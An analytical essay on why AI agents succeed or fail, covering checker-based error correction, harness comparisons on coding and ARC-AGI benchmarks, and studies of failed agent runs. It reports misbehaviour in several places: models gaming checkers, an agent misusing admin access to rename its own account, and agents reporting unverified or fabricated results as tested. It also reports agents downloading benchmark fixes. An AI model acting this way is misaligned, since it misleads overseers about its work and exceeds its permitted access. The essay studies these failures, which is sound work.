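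Cheating also makes the arithmetic above less reliable, because it treats f as a fixed property of the checker. A more capable model may be better at finding wrong answers that pass. Suppose the strong model in the table learns to get half of its wrong answers accepted instead of 5 per cent. The share of accepted answers that are right then falls from 96 to 73 per cent, although neither the model's accuracy nor the tests have changed. More repairs would pass, so a hotel that judged the agent by that number would think it had improved.

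### How many good checkers are there?

The number of formal proofs in mathematics is growing fast. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. In October, the company announced two further results, each of which it had formalised in Lean the day after its models found the proof, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*. If formalising stays this quick, the share of results without a Lean proof should shrink, and the shortage will then be of people who can tell whether a formal statement is the right one. Buzzard has already complained that the companies do only part of the job.

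Other work lacks the library of agreed definitions that makes this possible. A programmer could use Lean to prove that a hotel's booking code charges for every night from arrival to departure. The code could still charge guests wrongly if the hotel had a different rule for late check-outs and nobody had put it in the specification.

Developers of agents have good reason to let a model write the tests, because it makes checkers cheaper. Stroebl and colleagues relied on tests written by people and did not settle how well model-written tests would work, but they warn that such tests may also reject correct programs. A more basic problem is that the tests and the repair may come from the same misunderstanding. An agent that counts the day of departure as a night will write a test that expects three nights instead of two for a stay from Monday to Wednesday, and its incorrect repair will pass.

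So checkers extend what an unreliable model can do mostly where someone has already defined a right answer in a form a computer can apply. Mathematics and well-tested software are large areas of this kind, and a model that is seldom right can still be useful in them. Elsewhere t/f is small, so the odds of a right answer depend mainly on the model's accuracy.

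## Do better models still need elaborate harnesses?

Besides running checks, a harness controls what the model reads, which tools it can use, and what happens when the record of its work gets too long. If better models make most of this unnecessary, that supports the claim that scaling needs only a simple, general harness.

The simplest thing the hotel could do is word its request to the agent well. It could also put the model in a minimal tool loop such as mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and adds each command and its output to the conversation. The attempt ends when the conversation outgrows the model's context. A third option is an elaborate harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or the open-source OpenCode. These have separate tools for searching, reading and editing files, and they summarise the conversation when it gets long, which developers call *compaction*.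 Elaborate harnesses may also keep a written plan, or pass parts of the job to *subagents*, further copies of the model with their own instructions. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured the instructions and tool descriptions that a harness sends with every step, and found about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code.

### Does "think step by step" still help?

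In 2022, researchers found that large language models often did better on reasoning problems if the prompt told them to write out their steps. Reasoning models are trained to do this without being told, so the instruction helps them little. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its reasoning model R1 consistently did worse when the prompt included worked examples, another standard technique. It advised users to just describe the problem and the output they wanted.

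More recently, in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models write harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. Of the 57 harnesses, the 45 that told GPT-5.4-mini to reason step by step averaged 76.5 per cent on a set of tests, compared with 75.8 per cent for the other 12. The harnesses differed in many other ways, so this is only a correlation. Measures aimed at a particular mistake were associated with larger gains. Harnesses that dealt explicitly with whether a question asked for the most or the least likely explanation averaged 9 points more than those that didn't.

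A prompt can also carry information, which better models still need. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) distinguishes how a request is worded from *context engineering*, which means choosing what information the model gets and when. A better model depends less on careful wording, but if the hotel doesn't count the day of departure as a night, somebody still has to tell the agent or write it down where the agent will look.

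### The same model in different harnesses

On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real bugs, elaborate harnesses seem to matter much less than they did. Guo and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 76.8 per cent of the bugs in a harness of about 100 lines and 77.6 per cent in an elaborate one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had fixed between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent, depending on the harness.

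*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in the benchmark's public results. OpenHands, a richer harness, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 points with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet.

They then ran their own experiment on 300 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, using five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models. OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by about 6 percentage points (about 18 bugs) with Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, and by 2.67 points (8 bugs) with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. The DeepSeek results were less consistent. OpenCode hardly helped R1, helped the middle models more, and was nearly level with mini-SWE-agent on V4-Pro, at 34.3 per cent to 33.7.

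Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't make use of a complex harness and a strong one doesn't need it for such bugs. That is plausible, but with only five models, a rise followed by a fall could easily appear by chance. They also ran the models with reasoning switched off, so the results may not apply to normal use.

### Swapping the harness or running it again

An agent's score also varies between runs of the same set-up. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten such runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. That is as large as OpenCode's best lead with the Qwen models. They therefore compared the effect of swapping harnesses with the effect of rerunning the same one.

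They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest bugs, a typical rerun changed the outcome for 13 per cent of the bugs, and so did a typical swap of harness. Swapping the model changed the outcome for 26 per cent. Four of the models also attempted 445 easier bugs (where a cell has two figures, the second is from a rerun):

| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 bugs) |
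|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5%, 70.3% | 79.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 93.4% |
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 95.1% |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points on average across the four models, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Claude Code was slightly behind with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where it should have had its clearest lead if elaborate harnesses mainly made up for weak models. mini-SWE-agent's minimal loop was already good enough for the weaker models to fix bugs of this kind.

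The largest gap in the table probably comes from a fault in OpenCode. When a reply from Qwen3.8-27B hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest bugs, though by less than 2 points on the easier ones. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that the best harness depends on the model. OpenAI's Codex CLI did best with two of the paper's four models, and OpenCode did best with the other two.

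*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses and found a more consistent winner, Hermes Agent, which came first with all three models tested. The nanobot harness trailed it by 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash but by only 2.1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Such gaps can depend on how well the researchers connected each harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han point out that one harness in this benchmark scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection and 73.4 per cent with a full one.

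Internet access can also distort these comparisons, which may then measure how easy each harness makes it to look up the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71 per cent of their attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut the agents off from the network.

The choice of harness had a larger effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode and brought no detectable gain. But the simplest harness isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because it took 141 steps per bug, compared with Claude Code's 104, and it resends the whole conversation at every step.

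Fixing a single bug may be too short a task to need much planning or memory. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested longer work by giving agents a series of requests to change the same software. With Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, none of three richer harnesses completed more of these series than mini-SWE-agent. Its lead ranged from zero to 29 points, although in seven of the twelve pairings of model and richer harness the difference could be due to chance. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the richer harnesses raised the rate of regressions, in which new work breaks something that used to work, from 26 per cent to between 36 and 62 per cent. But each harness started afresh for every request, so one with a good memory had little chance to use it.

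### Writing a whole program

On more open-ended work, Hu and colleagues found that stronger models gained more from the elaborate harness, the reverse of the trend in bug fixing. In ProgramBench, an agent can run an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves the same way, which may take tens of thousands of lines of code. OpenCode gave the weaker models no extra help on this task, and only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in it than in mini-SWE-agent. On GitTaskBench, a set of 54 varied tasks that involve using existing software projects, OpenCode's advantage began with Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1.

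To find out why, they added five components to mini-SWE-agent, first one at a time and then together, and ran each version on all 200 ProgramBench tasks.

| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| with compaction | 38.0 | 41.3 |
| with file tools | 47.5 | 48.7 |
| with task-specific subagents | 48.8 | 49.6 |
| with all five components | 50.3 | 51.4 |
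| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

The other two components, a written plan and a library of instructions the agent could look up, helped less. A set of subagents with general roles, such as designing the architecture or generating code, lowered the scores. The subagents that helped had jobs specific to ProgramBench. They studied the original program, compared its outputs with the new program's, and reviewed the finished work.

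Comparing outputs is an unusually good check, because the original program supplies the right answer for any input. Much of the gain may therefore come from error correction that this benchmark makes easy. When the agent used mini-SWE-agent to copy jq, a data-processing tool, it tried out the original 133 times and its copy passed 25 per cent of the tests. With all five components, it tried out the original 43 times and its copy passed 68 per cent. For a calendar program, however, trials rose from 3 to 45, and the share of tests passed rose from 62 to 75 per cent. An overhaul of the hotel's booking system would allow the same comparison wherever the new version should behave like the old one, but not where the old one was wrong.

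### Harnesses for weak models

Very small models can need far more help just to finish a task. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested models with between 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters on 18 tasks such as cleaning data and writing reports. Mingbird, a harness they built for small models, had the highest average score at every size. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest model averaged 0.66 in Mingbird and at most 0.19 in the other four harnesses. The largest averaged 0.97 in Mingbird and between 0.15 and 0.89 in the others. These averages are rough, since repeating some runs changed them by up to 0.23.

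Wang and Huang designed Mingbird around six checks that run before it accepts a model's claim to have finished. Switching all six off made no clear difference. But when they removed a rule that stops the model from repeating the same command, the smallest model's score fell by 0.41, and it produced none of the required files on eight jobs where it had made progress with the rule. In another harness, pi, the same model tried to list the files in a folder 274 times, using an identical command 273 times, and the error messages eventually filled its context. This looks like an extreme case of self-conditioning, and a rule that interrupts the loop was a simple remedy.

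The harnesses often missed these failures. Of 357 runs, 127 produced none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally, as if the work were done.

Qian's team obtained their large gains in a different way, using four tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe, such as where someone thinks an object is after it was moved while she was out of the room. The model that built the harness saw about 5 per cent of the questions with their answers and could revise its design before the final test. GPT-5.4-mini scored 49 per cent by itself, 76 per cent on average with the harnesses, and 91 per cent with the best one. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62 per cent without a harness.

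In the best harness, ordinary code or fixed rules answered 86 per cent of the questions. This shows that a strong model can turn its understanding of a narrow kind of question into a program, but it is little evidence of how much a weak model can achieve with support. One of the four tests was especially easy to reduce to rules, and several builders got GPT-5.4-mini close to 100 per cent on it.

Such a harness isn't simple or general, so it wouldn't satisfy the fourth claim about scaling, but no human expert had to write it. If strong models can produce specialised harnesses on demand, needing them is a weaker objection to scaling. However, Qian's builders had labelled examples to learn from, and the hotel would have few for deciding when to rebuild its software.

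### What a shrinking gain can mean

The same experiment shows that a harness can seem to matter less with a stronger model because the model has fewer errors to correct. Five builders wrote harnesses for both GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash. GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 points on average and Gemini-3.5-flash only 11, but Gemini-3.5-flash started at 76 per cent. The harnesses removed nearly the same share of each model's errors, about 51 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and 46 per cent for Gemini-3.5-flash, and that share is what matters in the horizon formula.

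Qian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the gain from a harness and the room for improvement. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a gain can't exceed the room for improvement. A harness can also turn right answers into wrong ones, as a review can. On one test, Gemini-3.5-flash scored 98 per cent without a harness and averaged 96 per cent across the harnesses.

A ceiling doesn't explain all the results on bug fixing. By the same calculation, OpenHands removed 29 per cent of the failures that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in mini-SWE-agent, but only 16 per cent of Claude 4 Sonnet's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was far from the ceiling on SWE-bench Pro, where it failed to fix about two-thirds of the bugs, but OpenCode still added less than a point to its score.

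These models may have learned to do what the harness used to do for them. An older model needed special tools and instructions to find the relevant code, change it and test the change. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers have since trained models heavily on this kind of work. A newer model can do it all from a command line. Liu and Han's results fit this explanation. Removing Claude Code's editing tools, removing its shell, or using a version from a year earlier each changed Claude Opus 5's result on the 45 hardest bugs by at most one bug. A model also edited about the same files after a change of harness as it did in a rerun with the same harness.

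But a harness could also stop helping because it never contained the information needed to fix the remaining bugs, such as the hotel's rule for counting nights. To show that a model has absorbed a harness, researchers need to look at what the model does without it. The Harness-Zero team did this by counting how many habits from a specialised harness their model kept in a bare one. There is also a limit to what a model can absorb, since Gai's team proved that some harnesses do things that a model can't reproduce when it answers after only a short chain of reasoning.

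SWE-bench Verified can no longer separate these explanations for the best models. Claude Opus 5.5 fixes about 95 per cent of the benchmark's bugs, which leaves little room for any harness to help. Because the benchmark has faulty tests, the high score may also partly reflect memorised fixes.

Even when there is plenty of room for improvement, the answer can depend on which harnesses are compared. In Wang and Huang's experiment, Mingbird's lead over the next-best harness fell from 0.46 with the smallest model to 0.07 with the largest, which suggests that harnesses matter less as models grow. But the gap between the best and worst harnesses rose from 0.65 to 0.78, which suggests the opposite. The lead shrank because another harness nearly caught up, while the gap stayed wide because one harness required a reply format that the Qwen models rarely produced at any size. Wang and Huang conclude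 that they can't tell from their data whether the effect of a harness grows or shrinks with model size.

Training can also make a model depend on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. A similar dependence may explain the largest harness effect reported for a leading model in 2026.

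### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, finds the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In February 2026, a harness that Johan Land had built around existing models reached 72.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Within days, an upgraded version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 per cent. By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Land's harness soon lost its lead, although Deep Think also uses a lot of inference compute on each answer.

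ARC-AGI-3 consists of games. The player sees a grid and can take actions, but nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything lowers the score.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the record when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of dropping old text. Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and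 it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied that it uses standard settings, without features specific to one company, to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. It later began to publish results for both kinds of harness. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for OpenAI's next model:

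| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Its best run also cost less in the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness.

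Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which many people compared, come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent, a large improvement due to the model. Changing the harness added another 37 points to Astra's score. A similar change had given Sol 25 points on the public games. The two sets of games differ, so these gains aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that the better model needed its harness less.

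OpenAI concludes that a benchmark score always measures the model together with its settings, and that testers should use the settings the company uses in its own products. It trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so discarding that reasoning puts them in an unfamiliar situation. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down. It also wants to compare different companies' models under the same conditions.

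Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. A hotel hiring an agent should care about the score with the settings it would use. The Standard harness is a better test of whether the model can manage its own memory, and Astra still fell well short there.

The Provider Adapter matters to the dispute about scaling because it adds so little. It keeps information that the model has already produced and summarises it when there is too much. It has no plan, reviewer or knowledge of the games. By contrast, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called DreamTeam, in which six agents with fixed roles share files and build a working model of each game. It scored 38.1 per cent on the public games in May, almost the same as Sol with OpenAI's two settings, though community results are self-reported and the underlying models may differ. Another entry, with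 "maximum human intelligence built into" its harness, reached 95.3 per cent, so a high score can reflect the work of the people who wrote the harness.

Compaction, which summarizes earlier text, helped on ARC-AGI-3 but lowered scores on ProgramBench, probably because the two experiments compared it with different alternatives. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 experiment compared it with deleting the oldest text, and a summary keeps some of that information. Hu's ProgramBench experiment compared it with keeping the full record, and the summaries probably lost details that the agent needed later. A developer therefore can't assume that a component that helps in one harness will help in another.

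Evidence from bug fixing and ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a strong model can often do without an elaborate harness, but that even a very strong one can do badly if the harness discards what it has learned. The best evidence for elaborate harnesses comes from ProgramBench, where the most useful additions were file tools and subagents that could compare the new program with a working original. ARC-AGI-3 also gives the agent clear feedback, since its games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says these games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

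## Why do agents still fail on open-ended work?

When an agent plays a game with fixed rules or copies a working program, its mistakes soon show up as a lost level or a wrong output. Office work and research often give no such signal. Every command can run without an error message even if the agent's plan was wrong from the start.

### The agent that renamed its own account

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company that other researchers built to test agents. The agent, running Amazon's Nova Pro model, had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy the repository and start a server. It had an administrator's account on the company chat. It opened the user administration page and changed its own account name to Alex Turner instead of looking up the colleague in the directory.

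The agent then guessed two web addresses and ran two searches, without success. It opened a conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". The harness then prompted it to continue 81 times, and each time it replied that it was waiting for Alex Turner. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

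The agent had seen enough to recognize its mistakes, since the directory now listed two people called Alex Turner and the chat window showed that the message had gone to Mike Chen. Wang and colleagues suggest three rules that would have helped: forbid changes to the user directory, check each recipient against the intended one, and call for help after several identical turns of waiting. The last rule is general enough for any harness. The first two are easy to write after seeing this failure but harder to think of beforehand.

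### What happened in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues then examined 95 other failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. Nearly all the runs came from Magentic-One, in which one agent directs specialists such as a web surfer and a coder, or CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of experts. For each run, the researchers recorded the earliest error whose effects reached the final failure, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it, who noticed, and what happened next.

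In the runs from those two systems, the error typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through, and the failure became visible after another two-thirds of the run. Across all 95 runs, about two in five errors were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information. Another quarter were fabrications, in which an agent stated a fact it had never looked up or gave a tool a made-up file path.

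| What the record of the run shows | Runs (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error, before the failure | 68 |
| – an agent acted on it | 7 |
| – an agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| – an agent received it and never mentioned it | 41 |
| – no agent saw it | 1 |
| Someone or something flagged a problem | 29 |
| A response removed the faulty state | 0 |

Evidence against the error appeared in 72 per cent of the runs, and in 88 per cent of those an agent received it and did not act on it. In one run, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

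Detecting a problem didn't help much either. In many of the runs, Magentic-One detected that it was looping and made a new plan. The new plan usually changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

The researchers judge that an independent model reading the unused evidence could have caught 74 per cent of the errors. But nobody has rerun the agents with such a model, and it might have ignored the evidence too.

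### What a sample of failures can't show

The finding that no response removed the faulty state mostly follows from the method, so it doesn't prove that agents can't recover. The researchers recorded the error that caused each failure, which could not be one the agents had fully repaired. In 11 runs, Wang and colleagues picked a later error than the one people had previously labelled as decisive, and in most of these the agents had fixed the labelled error. Estimating how often agents repair their mistakes would require successful runs too.

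Anthropic's language model Claude did the annotation, and no person has checked a sample of it. In 88 runs with human labels, Claude picked a step within one of the human choice 59 per cent of the time. Claude and the human labellers were answering slightly different questions, so perfect agreement wasn't the aim.

The runs also come from collections published in 2025, before the current models existed, and most of the tasks were questions with definite answers, so the runs are indirect evidence about open-ended work today. The model didn't cause some of the failures. In 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs, the harness printed a final answer that no agent had produced, typically after the model provider's content filter had crashed the agent in charge.

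### How long an error stays in a run

In the horizon formula, r is the share of errors that someone repairs before they do damage. A small model in the paper by Wang and colleagues shows what r depends on. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q. A run that contains an error either clears it, with probability c, or turns it into a permanent failure, with probability b. The share of errors that get repaired in the end is then

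r = c / (c + b)

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 3 per cent chance of making an error at each step (q), and that an uncleared error has a 5 per cent chance per step of causing permanent failure (b). An agent that never clears its errors has an 11 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps without permanent failure. If it has a 25 per cent chance per step of clearing an error, it clears five-sixths of its errors before they cause permanent failure (r), and its chance of getting through rises to 64 per cent. The rate of new errors is the same in both cases.

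An agent that notices errors slowly can therefore still do well if the errors take a long time to cause harm. In the 95 failed runs, the agents generally had plenty of time and most had the evidence, but they didn't use it to revise their conclusions.

### Errors that retries, votes and checkpoints miss

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of an agent's state that the harness can restore when something goes wrong. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring a checkpoint from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. But the harness would first have to know where the error was. In the original tests on the larger collection, the best automatic method found the decisive step only 14.2 per cent of the time.

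In another 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In ten of the CaptainAgent runs, for example, the manager had given its team a garbled or different task. However many times the team retried and voted, it would still have answered the wrong question.

False information in an agent's memory causes similar trouble. In another published run, a team of agents was fixing a slider in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. One agent ran a test that opened an interactive window, which it couldn't operate, but it still reported that the bug was gone and added, "The above output is just an example". The planning agent thanked it, described the fix as tested and ended the job. If the job had continued, every retry and vote would have started from a false record that the test had passed. MAKER's votes on the Towers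 of Hanoi worked partly because each call started from the correct position of the discs.

Finally, no checkpoint can undo an action outside the agent's own computer. Restoring the agent in the simulated company would have removed its memory of renaming the account but left the account renamed. Retrying can make things worse. If the hotel's agent charges a guest's card and the confirmation gets lost, the agent may charge the card again. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53 per cent of trials.

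Ordinary software avoids double charges by attaching a unique key to each request, so the server can ignore repeats. This is harder with an agent, because the model may word the repeated request differently, which changes any key calculated from its text. Keys still help when the harness handles them properly. In another benchmark, LIMBO, a key on every request cut duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent.

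### Do agents change their minds?

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on simulated scientific work, so their evidence includes successes as well as failures. Some of their eight domains mainly required following a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required investigation, such as choosing chemical tests to identify the ions in a solution.

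The researchers tested three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, in each of two harnesses. One harness, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and actions, and the other has it call tools in a fixed format. They measured each model's knowledge and reasoning with separate questions, and fitted a statistical model to predict which tasks the agents would complete. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variation that the statistical model explained, the type and scope of the task for 30.1 per cent, and the harness for 1.5 per cent.

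The researchers conclude that better harnesses alone can't fix the agents' reasoning. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because it hardly varied the harness. Both harnesses were general loops with the same tools, while the models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024 without reasoning training, to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. A harness with an independent checker might have made more difference. Still, the result fits the comparisons on bug fixing, where swapping one general harness for another often changed little.

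The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step of the agents' reasoning as, for example, forming a hypothesis, testing it or updating a belief, although it was also one of the three models under test. In 68 per cent of runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. The agent never updated a belief in 71 per cent of runs, and revised one in response to contrary evidence in only 26 per cent.

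Agents ignored evidence most often on the procedural tasks, in 82 per cent of runs, but they also did best on those tasks, so ignoring evidence doesn't always lead to failure. An agent that already knows the procedure can ignore a result without harm, but one that is trying to identify unknown ions has little other information to use. On the hardest versions of that task, even the best combination of model and harness scored below 60 per cent.

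Ríos-García and colleagues tested whether a good start helps agents by giving them the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps improved the results on a procedural task, but on the investigative work, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

They also measured how often an agent solved the same problem several times in a row. In identifying ions and working out molecular structures, this rate fell below 5 per cent after four to six attempts. The rate would stay constant if an agent either always or never solved a given problem, so some of these failures must have been due to chance. Retrying could help with those if there were a way to tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

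### Two research papers that failed review

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) started with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave the central question of each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and time on GPUs. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

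The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it every time. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about error loops expected the agents to get stuck in one. Instead, the two agents kept finding and fixing small technical errors for days, which suggests that such errors aren't what stops agents on long tasks.

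The graders still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One question was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer matches the kind it was built for. The agent thought of six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, after small tests mostly on artificial data. It spent much of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The grader called this argument a "'proof by example' fallacy". On the other question, about the personalities that language models adopt, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

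Both agents had a checker, a subagent that saw only the finished paper. It reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later complained about. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A checker is useful when a rejection leads to a new attempt, but these agents kept revising the old one. They could have started again, since both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. More inference compute doesn't help if the agent doesn't see a reason to use it.

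We can't tell how good the checker was, because both papers were bad and it might have rejected good ones too. An outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting some early drafts, and the agents relied too much on its recommendations.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on data changes with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own harness, Codex. This agent found a real dataset, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days and failed in much the same way.

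Two questions are a small sample, and the graders had already answered both in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. The core team acknowledges that it may be biased, because some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Both models have since had stronger successors. But the graders objected to the choices of data and approach, and executing the same plan more accurately would not have resolved those objections.

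### The person who steps in

Even these agents had some human help. The researchers fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite. In everyday use, people usually give agents more help than this.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reports that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases.

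The person is part of the error correction here, and r in the horizon formula includes the errors that she catches. To see what the agent did by itself, let S be the success rate with a person available and v the share of successes in which she intervened. The share of all tasks that succeeded without any intervention is

S × (1 − v)

If 80 per cent of the tasks succeeded (S) and 55 per cent of those successes had help (v), then 36 per cent of the tasks succeeded without help. Both inputs are assumptions, as OpenAI's text gives only "over half" for v. For a six-hour task with a constant failure rate, an 80 per cent success rate corresponds to a 50 per cent horizon of about 19 hours, and a 36 per cent success rate corresponds to about 4 hours.

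The success rate without supervision probably lies between 36 and 80 per cent. Some interventions may only have saved time. Others may have supplied information that even a flawless agent would have needed and couldn't have found, such as the hotel's rule for counting nights. OpenAI's figure doesn't separate either kind from corrections of mistakes. OpenAI also reports that high-level planning is a tiny fraction of what its researchers use agents for, so people still do most of the work that the agents in the Kirgis experiment did badly.

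Other companies also rely on people. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much supervision a system needs. In another study they cite, two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy without human help, but to reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of cases and the other 29.6 per cent.

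People also miss agents' mistakes. In one study, 36 participants overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed faults that produced no error message, because they ran routine checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular problem.

### The port of Bun to Rust

Agents have finished some very long jobs. Before the NeurIPS study, the same group ran an experiment in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app by itself. Agents also translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another, which was a far larger job.

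In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used many copies of Claude, mostly a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, to translate Bun, which he had created, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes had caused many of its crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the translation would have taken a small team of engineers a year. He works for Anthropic, which develops Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he has a conflict of interest.

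The result seems to work. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes finding signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code.

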